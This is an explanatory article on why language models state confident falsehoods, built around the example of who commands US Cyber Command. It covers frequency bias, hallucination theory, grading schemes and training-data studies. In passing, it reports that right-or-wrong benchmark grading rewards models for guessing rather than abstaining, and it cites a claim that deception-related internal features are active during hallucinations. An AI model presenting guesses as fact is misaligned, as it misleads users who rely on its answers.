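# Why language models give confident wrong answers: statistical bias, hallucination and the question of who heads US Cyber Command

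## The question about US Cyber Command and how a language model answers it

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a fluent statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a passage. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Hallucinations range from a wrong date in a biography to an invented court case, and they have the same tone and grammar as correct answers. They result largely from the statistics of the text a model learns from, though later stages of training can strengthen or weaken the tendency.

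The question of who commands US Cyber Command can illustrate how a language model comes to give a confident wrong answer. The command conducts the American military's offensive and defensive operations in computer networks. Its commander also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence agency with which it shares a campus at Fort Meade, Maryland. The commander's name is public, but the correct answer has changed several times in a few years. No published transcript appears to record a named model making this particular mistake, so the example is only an illustration.

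### The post and its holders

General Paul Nakasone took command of US Cyber Command from Admiral Mike Rogers on 4 May 2018, according to Intelligence Community News' *General Paul Nakasone assumes command of NSA, USCYBERCOM*. General Timothy Haugh succeeded him on 2 February 2024 (NSA, 2024). According to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command, engaged in war with Iran, gets new commander* (2026), President Trump fired Haugh in April 2025, and the deputy commander, Lieutenant General William Hartman, led the command for most of the following year.

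The Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd, an Army officer, on 10 March 2026 by 71 votes to 29. U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber National Mission Force conducts change of command* (2026) shows that Hartman was still presiding over ceremonies as acting commander three days later. NSA's official biography, *General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, and Intelligence Online's *Joshua Rudd, l'officier des forces spéciales au chevet d'une NSA convalescente* (2026) both date Rudd's start to 20 March 2026, though some reference lists have 16 March. Rudd still held both jobs in September 2026, when Matishak's *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (2026) described his plans for the agency.

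Even the public record is somewhat inconsistent. A Reuters dispatch, printed as The Straits Times' *US Senate confirms National Security Agency director, ending long vacancy*, treated the position as vacant from Haugh's dismissal onwards, although Hartman was doing the work. In late 2025 a well-informed person could have answered "Hartman, acting" or "nobody, officially". Related offices also have similar titles. The national cyber director, for instance, is a White House official who does not command military units, and Yeni Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director* concerns a change only in that office. Language models learn from text like this, in which names and titles overlap.

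### From question to answer

Software cuts the question into tokens before the model processes it. A token is a short string of characters, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a punctuation mark. "Command" will usually be a single token, while a surname such as Nakasone may take two or three. From the sequence of tokens, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which has many thousands of entries. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities, which add up to one and apply only to the next token.

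Software then picks one token. It can always take the most likely token, or it can sample, which means drawing at random so that a token with a probability of 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Micah Musser, a research analyst at Georgetown University, explained in the 2023 Breaking Defense article *Pentagon should experiment with AIs like ChatGPT* that the model scores every word in its vocabulary and selects one of the more likely ones, somewhat at random. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer sequence, so an answer of thirty tokens takes thirty rounds.

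The tokens a model picks early in an answer constrain the ones it picks later. If the answer begins "The commander of US Cyber Command is General", Hartman is already less likely to follow, because he served as a lieutenant general, while Nakasone, Haugh and Rudd have all held the rank of general. If the next tokens spell Nakasone, later tokens will tend to fit him, such as the Army, the year 2018 and the directorship of the NSA. The answer then names the wrong man but includes several accurate details about him, which make it more convincing.

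The scores depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in a very large collection of text from the web, books and other sources. An algorithm calculates a penalty for each prediction, usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats the process on more text. For the largest models, this covers trillions of tokens.

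Nothing in this penalty checks whether a passage is true, or whether it is still true. An article of 2021 that called Nakasone the commander of US Cyber Command was correct in 2021. A model can therefore learn an answer that is now wrong from text without a single error in it. (Theorists have gone further and proved, under stated assumptions, that some false answers are to be expected from pretraining even on clean data.)

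A model fresh from pretraining mostly just continues text. It may well follow "Who commands US Cyber Command?" with another question, as if the passage came from a quiz. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by showing it example answers and rewarding outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly. This can train the model to give the name in one sentence, attach a date to it, or answer "I don't know." Post-training works poorly for keeping a large number of facts up to date, because the examples cover only a small fraction of what people ask.

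The training cutoff is the date after which little or no text entered the training data. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2024 was trained on text that names Haugh as commander and on nothing about his dismissal. If the cutoff is at the end of 2025, the latest text describes Hartman as acting commander and Rudd as Trump's nominee. Only a model whose data extend past March 2026 can have learned directly that Rudd took over. Even then, its data cover the last few months before the cutoff more thinly than later data will, because people go on writing about an appointment for years.

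An assistant can use information from after its training cutoff through retrieval, which means fetching documents, for example by web search, and giving them to the model before it answers. One page would be enough for this question, because U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM HEADQUARTERS LEADERS* lists Rudd at the top. The steps described here apply to a model that answers from its parameters alone.

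The model sounds confident because newspapers and encyclopaedias state a commander's name without qualification, as do most example answers in post-training. The sentence "The commander is General Nakasone" has the same wording whether the model gave the name a probability of 0.95 or 0.40, and the user doesn't see that probability.

### A worked example with invented counts

Suppose that the training text contains 7,250 passages that link the post of commander with a name: 6,000 with Nakasone, 900 with Haugh, 300 with Hartman and 50 with Rudd. These counts are invented, but their order is plausible, since Nakasone served far longer than the others and Rudd's months in the post would fall at the very end of the data. Suppose also that a crude model only copies these frequencies, and that each name is a single token.

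The result depends on how the software picks. When it samples, developers can adjust a setting called temperature (*T*). At *T* = 1, the software uses the model's probabilities unchanged. At other settings, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one, so a temperature below 1 favours whatever was already likely.

| Name | Invented passages | Sampling, *T* = 1 | Sampling, *T* = 0.5 | Always the likeliest name |
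|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakasone | 6,000 | 82.8% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Haugh | 900 | 12.4% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Hartman | 300 | 4.1% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Rudd | 50 | 0.7% | 0.007% | 0% |

At *T* = 1, the crude model outputs Nakasone about 83% of the time and Rudd, the correct answer, once in 145 attempts, although the training data contained the correct answer fifty times. Lowering the temperature, which people sometimes do to make a model more dependable, makes the correct answer rarer here. At *T* = 0.5, it comes up about once in 14,800 attempts, and it never comes up when the software always takes the most likely name.

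A model given only the bare question gets the lowest average pretraining penalty when its probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. With the four counts above, that penalty is 0.58 per passage. A model that gave Rudd 90% and divided the rest among the other three in proportion to their counts would be right about the present, but its average penalty would be 2.83, nearly five times as high. Training on this text would shift its probabilities back towards Nakasone.

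Frequency bias is a model's tendency to give an answer because it is common in the training text, whether or not it is true for the question. "Bias" here has the statistical sense of output that leans in one direction, such as giving Nakasone's name too often, and does not imply prejudice for or against anyone.

New text can also add to the mentions of a former commander. On 6 October 2026, more than two and a half years after Nakasone's departure, Otto (2026), in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*, reported his views on the agency's reorganisation. The word "former" tells a human reader that Nakasone is no longer in charge, but a raw count of names near the job would include the article as another mention of him. Former commanders give interviews and join company boards, and reports of these events repeat the old title. Nakasone held the post for five years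 and nine months, so there is a lot of such text about him.

Real models do better than the crude one because they use the whole context. A model can learn to continue "In 2021 the commander was" and "In April 2026 the commander was" with different names, just as it can learn that "former" rules a name out. Researchers have used real training data to measure how far accuracy still follows the counts. The Cyber Command question contains no date, so its wording gives the model little help. Some developers put the current date in hidden instructions before the user's words. That can make a careful answer more likely, such as the last known commander's name with a warning that he may have left, but it cannot supply a name the model never learned.

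### Outdated names, invented names, refusals and blocks

A user who puts the question to an assistant and does not get Rudd's name may have run into any of four failures.

An outdated name is one that used to be right. Nakasone, Haugh and Hartman would all count if the answer put them in the present tense. An answer such as "at the end of 2024 it was General Haugh" is true, so it is not a hallucination. Outdated names must have other causes besides the obvious one, the training cutoff. In May 2023 The Washington Times (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5, then the free version, how long the wall along the US–Mexico border was. The answer was a decade old and left out everything that Trump had added in his first term. ChatGPT had come out only in November 2022, so a cutoff alone hardly accounts for a figure that old. A likelier reason is the large amount of older text in the training data, though the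 newspaper did not test for it.

An invented name may belong to someone who never held the post, or to nobody. The closest documented parallel to the Cyber Command case is from Japan. Mogg reported in Digital Trends that Taro Kono, then the country's digital minister, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he was the prime minister. Kono had run for his party's leadership in 2021 and lost to Fumio Kishida, who was prime minister at the time of the exchange. News coverage of that contest must have repeatedly mentioned Kono alongside the office, which would explain the mistake, but no one has shown that it was the cause.

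Language models can invent much more than names. In *Errors From ChatGPT*, the cybersecurity scholar Herb Lin describes ChatGPT's account of his views. It included testimony to a committee he had never appeared before, with a quotation he could not find through Google. The account also mentioned a 2018 article. When he asked which article, ChatGPT apologised and replied that it had given no specific citation.

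A model's output is a refusal when it declines to answer. Researchers call it an abstention when the model declines because it doesn't know, as in "I don't know who holds the post now." An abstention leaves the user without a name, but it is not false. It may be the best available answer for a model that has no text later than 2025 and cannot search, especially if the model also names the last holder it knows of.

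A block comes from software outside the model. A filter may compare the output with a list of forbidden strings and cut the reply off when it finds a match, as happened in ChatGPT with a handful of personal names. The model may have been about to produce the correct name. More training data would not help, because the list causes the block. The user sees only a broken or missing answer and can mistake the block for a refusal.

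### Systematic and scattered errors

A wrong name can also be a systematic error, which the model repeats each time someone asks the question, or a scattered error, which changes from one attempt to the next. In the worked example, software that always takes the most likely name produces a purely systematic error. Sampling at *T* = 1 produces a mixture, mostly Nakasone with an occasional Haugh or Hartman.

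The difference matters to anyone who tries to catch errors by asking again. If the answer keeps changing, most of the versions must be wrong, so the user has a warning. Agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. With the invented counts, the chance that five samples all give Nakasone is about 39%. A majority vote over many samples would remove the scatter and choose Nakasone nearly every time. The chance of getting Rudd at least once in ten attempts is under 7%, and nothing would identify that answer as the right one.

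A 2023 test by Breaking Defense shows both patterns in chatbots that are now outdated. The publication asked several chatbots about two retired generals, Jack Shanahan and Michael Groen, who had each led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and had the two men check the answers. Both had official military biographies online. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified Shanahan as a retired Air Force officer and a former director of the centre. It also wrongly said he was a graduate of the Air Force Academy, a fighter pilot and an adviser to the AI company DeepMind, and nearly every date it gave was wrong, some by close to a decade. ChatGPT 4.0 gave other false jobs and dates for him and invented two children. For Groen, ChatGPT 3.5 summarised his opinions on AI well, but got his birthplace, his college and the year he entered service wrong.

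Both versions of ChatGPT replaced many of these errors with different ones when asked the same question again. This fits Musser's account of sampling, in which a model that has not memorised a specific fact, such as a year of graduation, gives many continuations a similar probability and picks among them by chance.

The false claim that Shanahan had been a pilot was different because it also appeared in Bard, a Google chatbot that ran on another model. Breaking Defense suggested that the systems were confusing the individual with the group. Many Air Force generals have been pilots, so text about them often contains the word "pilot". Groen similarly guessed that, in his own case, the many Marines called Michael on the internet had blended into a pattern of "mostly incorrect" elements. This is frequency bias again, but it comes from a category of people rather than one often-mentioned name.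 For Cyber Command, it would favour the name of a plausible general over "I don't know" whenever the model has no firm association between the post and the right person.

The test covered only two people, and the article does not report how many times the journalists repeated each question or how often each error recurred. Two companies' products both gave the answer "pilot", which suggests that something in the text both were trained on favored that claim, but this does not show that either model would have repeated it every time. To distinguish a systematic error from a scattered one, researchers would need to ask the same model the same question many times and count how often it gave each answer.

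## Theory of why trained models state falsehoods

A language model can produce falsehoods even if its training text contains no errors. The computer scientists Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech proved this in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) for facts that follow no pattern, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. They later extended the result with two colleagues and added an argument about the tests that developers use to rank models. Their work accounts well for scattered errors about obscure details but less well for a model naming a former head of US Cyber Command as the current one.

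### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and Vempala separate systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A model that has learned arithmetic can determine that 572 is less than 120,523 even if that comparison never appeared in its training text. But a stranger's birthday can't be derived from a rule, so if the training text omits it, the model has no basis for choosing among 365 dates.

To estimate how much is missing in this way, they used a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a small collection of text contains 20 statements of birthdays. Nine give Albert Einstein's, five give Marie Curie's, two give a local mayor's, and the other four come from obituaries of four people who appear nowhere else. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next statement will give a birthday not yet in the collection by taking the share of statements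 whose fact appears exactly once, here 4 out of 20, or 20%.

We can check this by taking out each of the 20 statements in turn and looking for the same birthday among the other 19. It is there for Einstein, Curie and the mayor, but not for the four people in the obituaries. So in four of the 20 trials, someone who had read the other 19 statements would not have seen the missing birthday.

A pretrained model imitates its training text, so about a fifth of the birthdays it writes should also be missing from that text. It has to guess these, and a guess is wrong 364 times out of 365. The expected error rate is therefore very close to 20%, the share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text.

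This argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply a similar condition to generated text. The pieces of information that a model generates with a given probability must occur in real text, on average, with the same probability. They look at pieces of information rather than single words because older models that predicted each word from the previous two were calibrated word by word, yet mostly produced gibberish.

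Their simplest bound holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ *MF* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

Here *MF* is the share of training facts that appear exactly once, *n* is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model departs from the condition above. The third term is tiny for statements about who ate what, when, where and why, because the false combinations far outnumber the true ones. Birthdays have only 364 false dates for each true one, so the term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points, and the formula guarantees nothing about them at that level of confidence. The 2025 theorem removed this weakness.

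The proof also assumes an idealised world. Documents are independent draws from a fixed source, each contains at most one arbitrary fact, none contains a falsehood, and nothing in the world changes. Facts missing from the training text must, on average, be about equally likely. Kalai and Vempala chose these conditions to show that errors arise even in favourable circumstances. However, real text can be easier to predict than text from their idealised world. If many people eat the same lunch every day, a model can learn the habit and guess correctly.

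Nobody had counted how many facts in a real training collection appear only once. Kalai and Vempala imagine that half of all posts about lunches might appear only once, in which case about half of a calibrated model's statements about lunches would be false. They expect the title of a book or article to appear several times, since authors and indexes repeat it, so their theorem gives no statistical reason for models to invent references. Invented references were still among the best-known hallucinations at the time, and Kalai and Vempala suggest models' limited capacity as one possible cause.

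### Generating statements and judging them

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model from China, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses cases like this to introduce a general theorem that connects writing statements with judging whether they are valid.

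Any language model can act as a judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The judge accepts a statement if the probability is above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. Half of the test for the judge consists of statements from real text, all of them valid, and half consists of false statements picked at random. The theorem says that a model which judges badly must also generate badly:

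err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model's output is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the test that the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements among all the plausible ones. The threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ is the calibration gap. It compares how much of the model's output, and how much of real text, consists of statements that the judge accepts.

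Suppose that real text mentions 1,000 people equally often and gives each one's birthday. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 false ones. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays, and for the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each of these guesses has a probability of 1 in 365,000, just under the threshold of 1 in 364,000, so the judge rejects them all, including the 200 correct ones. Those 200 are a fifth of real text and so a tenth of the test. With err_iiv at 0.1 and δ at zero, the error rate must be at least 19.7% by the theorem. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

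The factor of two arises because only half of the test is real text. In the example, a fifth of real text falls below the threshold, so a fifth of a calibrated model's output must fall there too. Nearly all of that output is false, because the 200 correct dates there are outnumbered by 72,800 wrong ones. The factor also holds for a judge that accepts falsehoods, because each falsehood above the threshold makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output but only half of 1/|E| of the test.

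A model could avoid these errors by writing only about the 800 people whose birthdays it has learned. All of its output would then be above the threshold, compared with 80% of real text, so the calibration gap δ would be 0.2 and the bound would fall just below zero.

Pretraining discourages this solution because the penalty gets very large when real text contains something the model gave almost no probability. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the average penalty when the probabilities of all the accepted statements are scaled up or down together. If δ is not zero, a small rescaling would lower the penalty, so a model at a minimum should have a δ at or near zero. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions fit this, since GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred outputs.

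The theorem also has a version for questions, in which "I don't know" counts as a valid answer. For arbitrary facts it leads back to the share seen once. Let *N* be the number of training examples and *sr* the share of them that contain the only answer to their question. For birthdays, with at least 99% probability,

err ≥ *sr* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With 100 million examples, a fifth of them seen once, and no calibration gap, the lower bound on the error rate is 18.0%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20.1% with these figures, so the bound could not be raised much. For the 20 statements in the earlier illustration, the correction for sample size is far above 100%, so the theorem gives no useful bound.

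This version assumes that correct answers are random and independent of one another, that each can be written in only one way, that users ask the same mix of questions as in the training text, and, again, that the training text contains no errors. The researchers expect real conditions to raise the error rate, which is plausible for false training text, but they do not prove it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version published in *Nature*, cites later experiments that largely confirm the link between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

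### Grading that rewards guesses

These bounds apply to models that have only been pretrained. Developers then spend much of post-training trying to remove false answers, with only partial success. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing someone's birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average, and any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention.

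"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, the score for an answer that does not help the user, while a fair answer containing factual errors can get 5 or 6.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many false answers. In a separate run for the 2026 paper, the newer model again had lower accuracy, 16.0% against 20.6%, because it abstained. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess,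 its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If a model's chance of being right is *c*, answering has an expected score of

*c* − (1 − *c*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

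which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, a slip that the 2026 version corrects.) A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should abstain. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same model expects 0.6 and should guess.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | Expected score of answering when 60% sure | Better choice |
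|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Examiners have long used penalties of this kind, and so have researchers who study hallucination. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model the penalty for an error, and to do this in mainstream tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that a separate hallucination test has little influence when a developer's headline results all come from tests that reward guessing.

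In February 2026 the researchers tested the idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a safeguard in which the model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. With no scoring rule in the question, the safeguard reduced false answers but lowered every model's accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. The researchers then stated in the question how much credit an abstention would earn. Half credit gives a model the same incentive as a one-point penalty for errors. Converted to that penalty's scale, the safeguard raised every model's average score, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.22 to 0.26 for Grok 4. With credits equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four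 models scored below zero on the converted scale without the safeguard, worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

The trial shows that a scoring rule can change which technique looks better. It does not show how much present-day hallucination comes from the way tests are scored, because the researchers did not train models under the two rules and compare them, though other groups have built similar penalties into training. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing when it does not.

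### The theory applied to US Cyber Command

The bound for facts seen once doesn't explain wrong answers about who commands US Cyber Command, because news reports, biographies and encyclopaedias repeat the commander's name many times. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about the capitals of countries. If every fact in a category appears repeatedly, *sr* is zero and the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get capitals wrong. They do worse with offices whose holders change, partly because the names of former holders are also repeated many times.

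The more general theorem doesn't fit either, because it assumes the training text contains no false statements. "General Nakasone commands US Cyber Command" was true for more than five years and is now false. As of the date of the question, 7,200 of the 7,250 invented passages in the worked example name the wrong person. Kalai and Vempala exclude such cases by assuming the world does not change. They mention outdated training data as a separate cause of hallucination that others had already identified.

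Calibration to the text does not prevent this error. The crude model in the worked example is perfectly calibrated to the text, and it assigns Nakasone a probability of 82.8%. But someone who asks the question today wants to know who holds the post now, and the probability that Nakasone does is zero.

Kalai and colleagues (2025) list several further causes of error, three of which could apply here. One is errors in the training data, or "garbage in, garbage out". Models repeat conspiracy theories and popular misconceptions from it. An outdated sentence has much the same effect, even if it was correct when written. Kalai and colleagues don't treat this cause formally because they consider the mechanism obvious, so their paper doesn't predict how often a wrong name must appear before a model gives it instead of the correct one. A theoretical model from 2026 addresses that question.

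Another cause is distribution shift, a difference between the training text and the conditions in which people use the model. The paper's example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which may be rare in training text and which some models may therefore get wrong. The Cyber Command question has shifted in a different way, because its wording is the same as in 2021 but the right answer has changed. For a model whose training text ends before March 2026, this shift and the mass of older text about Nakasone probably best explain the error.

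A model with later training data may have seen Rudd's name dozens of times and still output Nakasone. Kalai and colleagues would attribute this to a poor model, meaning one that fails to represent something it could have learned from its data. In their example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", at least partly because it processes the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. The 2026 paper also attributes invented book and article references to poor models, since most real titles appear more than once in training text. This explanation is limited because it rules out missing information as the cause but doesn't identify what in the model went wrong.

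The proposed scoring rule would not necessarily prevent the error. At a threshold of 0.75, the crude model's expected score for answering "Nakasone" would be 0.828 − 0.172 × 3 = 0.31, so it would answer and lose 3 points. Only a threshold above 0.83 would make it abstain. Penalties discourage answers to which the model assigns a low probability, such as a random birthday, but frequency bias leads it to assign a high probability to wrong answers.

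The theory fits other errors about military officers better. In Breaking Defense's test, ChatGPT gave wrong dates and colleges for two retired generals, and many of these errors changed when the journalists asked again. A graduation year is an arbitrary fact, and some training sets may contain it only once. But both men had official biographies online, which other sites may have copied, so even here the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data is a guess.

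### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several theorists have argued that no language model can be free of hallucinations. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and the correct output of a computable function, meaning one that some program could compute. Given any list of models, one can construct a function whose answer to the first question differs from the first model's, whose answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on, so that every model on the list is wrong at least once. This works however good the models are, but it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about ordinary questions.

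Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) studied a trade-off in models that must generalise beyond their training examples. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of this work, for broad classes of languages such a model will either produce invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by analyzing models with limited memory. It treats factual knowledge as the task of deciding which plausible statements are facts. A model with fixed memory can accept a false statement or reject a true one, and the paper's theorem limits how low the two error rates can be together. A stricter threshold for accepting statements reduces hallucination, but once a model reaches that limit, any further reduction requires either more memory or more forgetting and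 abstention. No setting is free of hallucination except in trivial cases.

Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program could answer questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. OpenAI also rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because models can abstain, but it accepts that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions are unanswerable. Kalai and Vempala, despite the word "must" in their title, warn against reading their theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable. The theorem applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated and more truthful.

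The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The program with the database avoids false statements by refusing to answer nearly every question, which is the loss of range described in the trade-off results. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, even "I don't know" would usually count as a mismatch. If hallucination means a false statement presented as fact, Kalai and colleagues are right that a system can avoid it in principle. The impossibility results still matter to anyone who wants a model with limited memory to answer almost every question and never be wrong.

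To abstain, a model also needs a way to recognise doubtful answers. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than answering correctly, and can even be easier for a small model. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in that language, whereas one with a little knowledge has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Outdated facts are harder to recognise because the older text doesn't mark them as outdated.

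### Errors as guesses

The writer Scott Alexander objects to the word "hallucination". In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, he compares a language model to a pupil who doesn't know the answer to an exam question. Most pupils will guess on a multiple-choice test, but embarrassment keeps most of them from writing "John Smith" whenever a history exam asks for a name, even though it would occasionally be right, and keeps even more from making up an essay with false citations. A model, he writes, has no shame, and over trillions of tokens of training even unlikely guesses are sometimes right. He finds it more puzzling that models ever decline to answer, which he attributes to post-training.

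Alexander rejects some critics' view that hallucinations show a model is only a blind pattern-matcher, arguing that people guess for the same reason. He also claims that models are aware of what they are doing, citing researchers' finding that internal features associated with deception are active during hallucinations. He considered calling the errors lies but decided against it because the model has no better answer to hide.

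Some readers of Astral Codex Ten disputed Alexander's account of training, correctly pointing out that pretraining penalises bad predictions. For an unknown birthday, a model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 has made the best prediction available. The prediction becomes a guess only when software picks one date and prints it without the probability. The rewards for guessing that Alexander had in mind come from right-or-wrong grading after pretraining, as Kalai and colleagues describe. One reader who sets zoology exams deducts 0.3 points for a wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only for students who are at least 23% sure.

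Other readers preferred the word "confabulation", which psychologists use for false memories that a person reports without intending to deceive. They doubted that a difference in internal activity shows that a model knows it is wrong, since brain activity can also differ between true and false memories even when the person notices no difference.

"Guess" is a good description of DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays for Kalai, but it fits the answer "Nakasone" less well. Alexander is describing answers that a model gives when it estimates a very low chance of being right, but a model trained on thousands of passages about Nakasone may give his name a high probability.

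## Studies of training data and factual error

Some developers publish their models' training data, so researchers can count how often a fact appears in it and compare that count with the model's answers. The makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish theirs, so most of the evidence on frequency bias comes from smaller, open models.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to thousands of quiz questions. A document was relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. To find these mentions, they ran software that recognises named people, places and things on 2.1 terabytes of text. They then asked models the questions without giving them any documents to consult.

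The largest BLOOM model, which has 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around ten relevant documents and more than 55% when it contained around ten thousand. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as the BLOOM model with 560 million parameters.

The counts are rough. The researchers read 300 of the documents their method had picked out and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. Simpler counts, such as the number of documents that mention Dante or the number that mention Florence, worked less well. They stopped predicting accuracy for questions where the two terms appeared together fewer than five times. For US Cyber Command, the relevant count would be the number of documents that connect the post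 with a particular name, not the number that mention Nakasone or Rudd.

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether rarely mentioned facts are simply harder by looking at human answers to the same kind of question. People were most accurate on questions that had few relevant documents, the opposite of the pattern in language models. This rules out confusing wording as the explanation, but the facts could still be harder to remember, because the people had the background text in front of them.

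A retraining experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. They then chose 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted all the relevant documents they had found, and trained a second model on the remaining data, about 70% of the original. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had started with many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, which both models answered badly. The documents therefore contribute to the answers, but the experiment compares many documents with almost none, so it doesn't show how much a model would gain from having, say, 500 documents about Rudd instead of 50.

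Different training collections also tended to cover the same facts most often. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the quiz questions by number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the correlations between the rankings were between 0.87 and 0.97. Models from competing companies may therefore be weak on the same facts, even if the companies gathered their text separately.

For the Cyber Command question, these results predict that a model will do badly as long as few documents link Rudd with the post, but not which wrong name it will give. The method counts only the documents that support the correct answer, so it treats a fact supported by 50 documents the same whether there is no competing answer or one supported by 6,000.

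### Later counts and newer models

Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model might need about a quadrillion parameters to answer rare questions well. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) found that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, was also less accurate on obscure subjects than on popular ones. Even on the paper's general-knowledge questions about the most popular subjects, GPT-4 got only 48% right.

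The most extensive recent study asked for academic references. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, had 38 models each list ten publications on 24 topics, from broad fields with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. Software checked the title, authors, year, venue and identifier of each reference and gave it a score between 0 and 1. For 16 of the models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

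quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ)

where *P* is the number of parameters, *S* is the number of publications on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The other symbols are constants estimated from the data. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and between 74% and 94% within a single family of models.

The formula uses logarithms, so each tenfold increase counts the same. In the steep middle of the curve, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08 across families. At these rates, a model would need to be a little over twice as large to do as well on a topic with a tenth of the literature.

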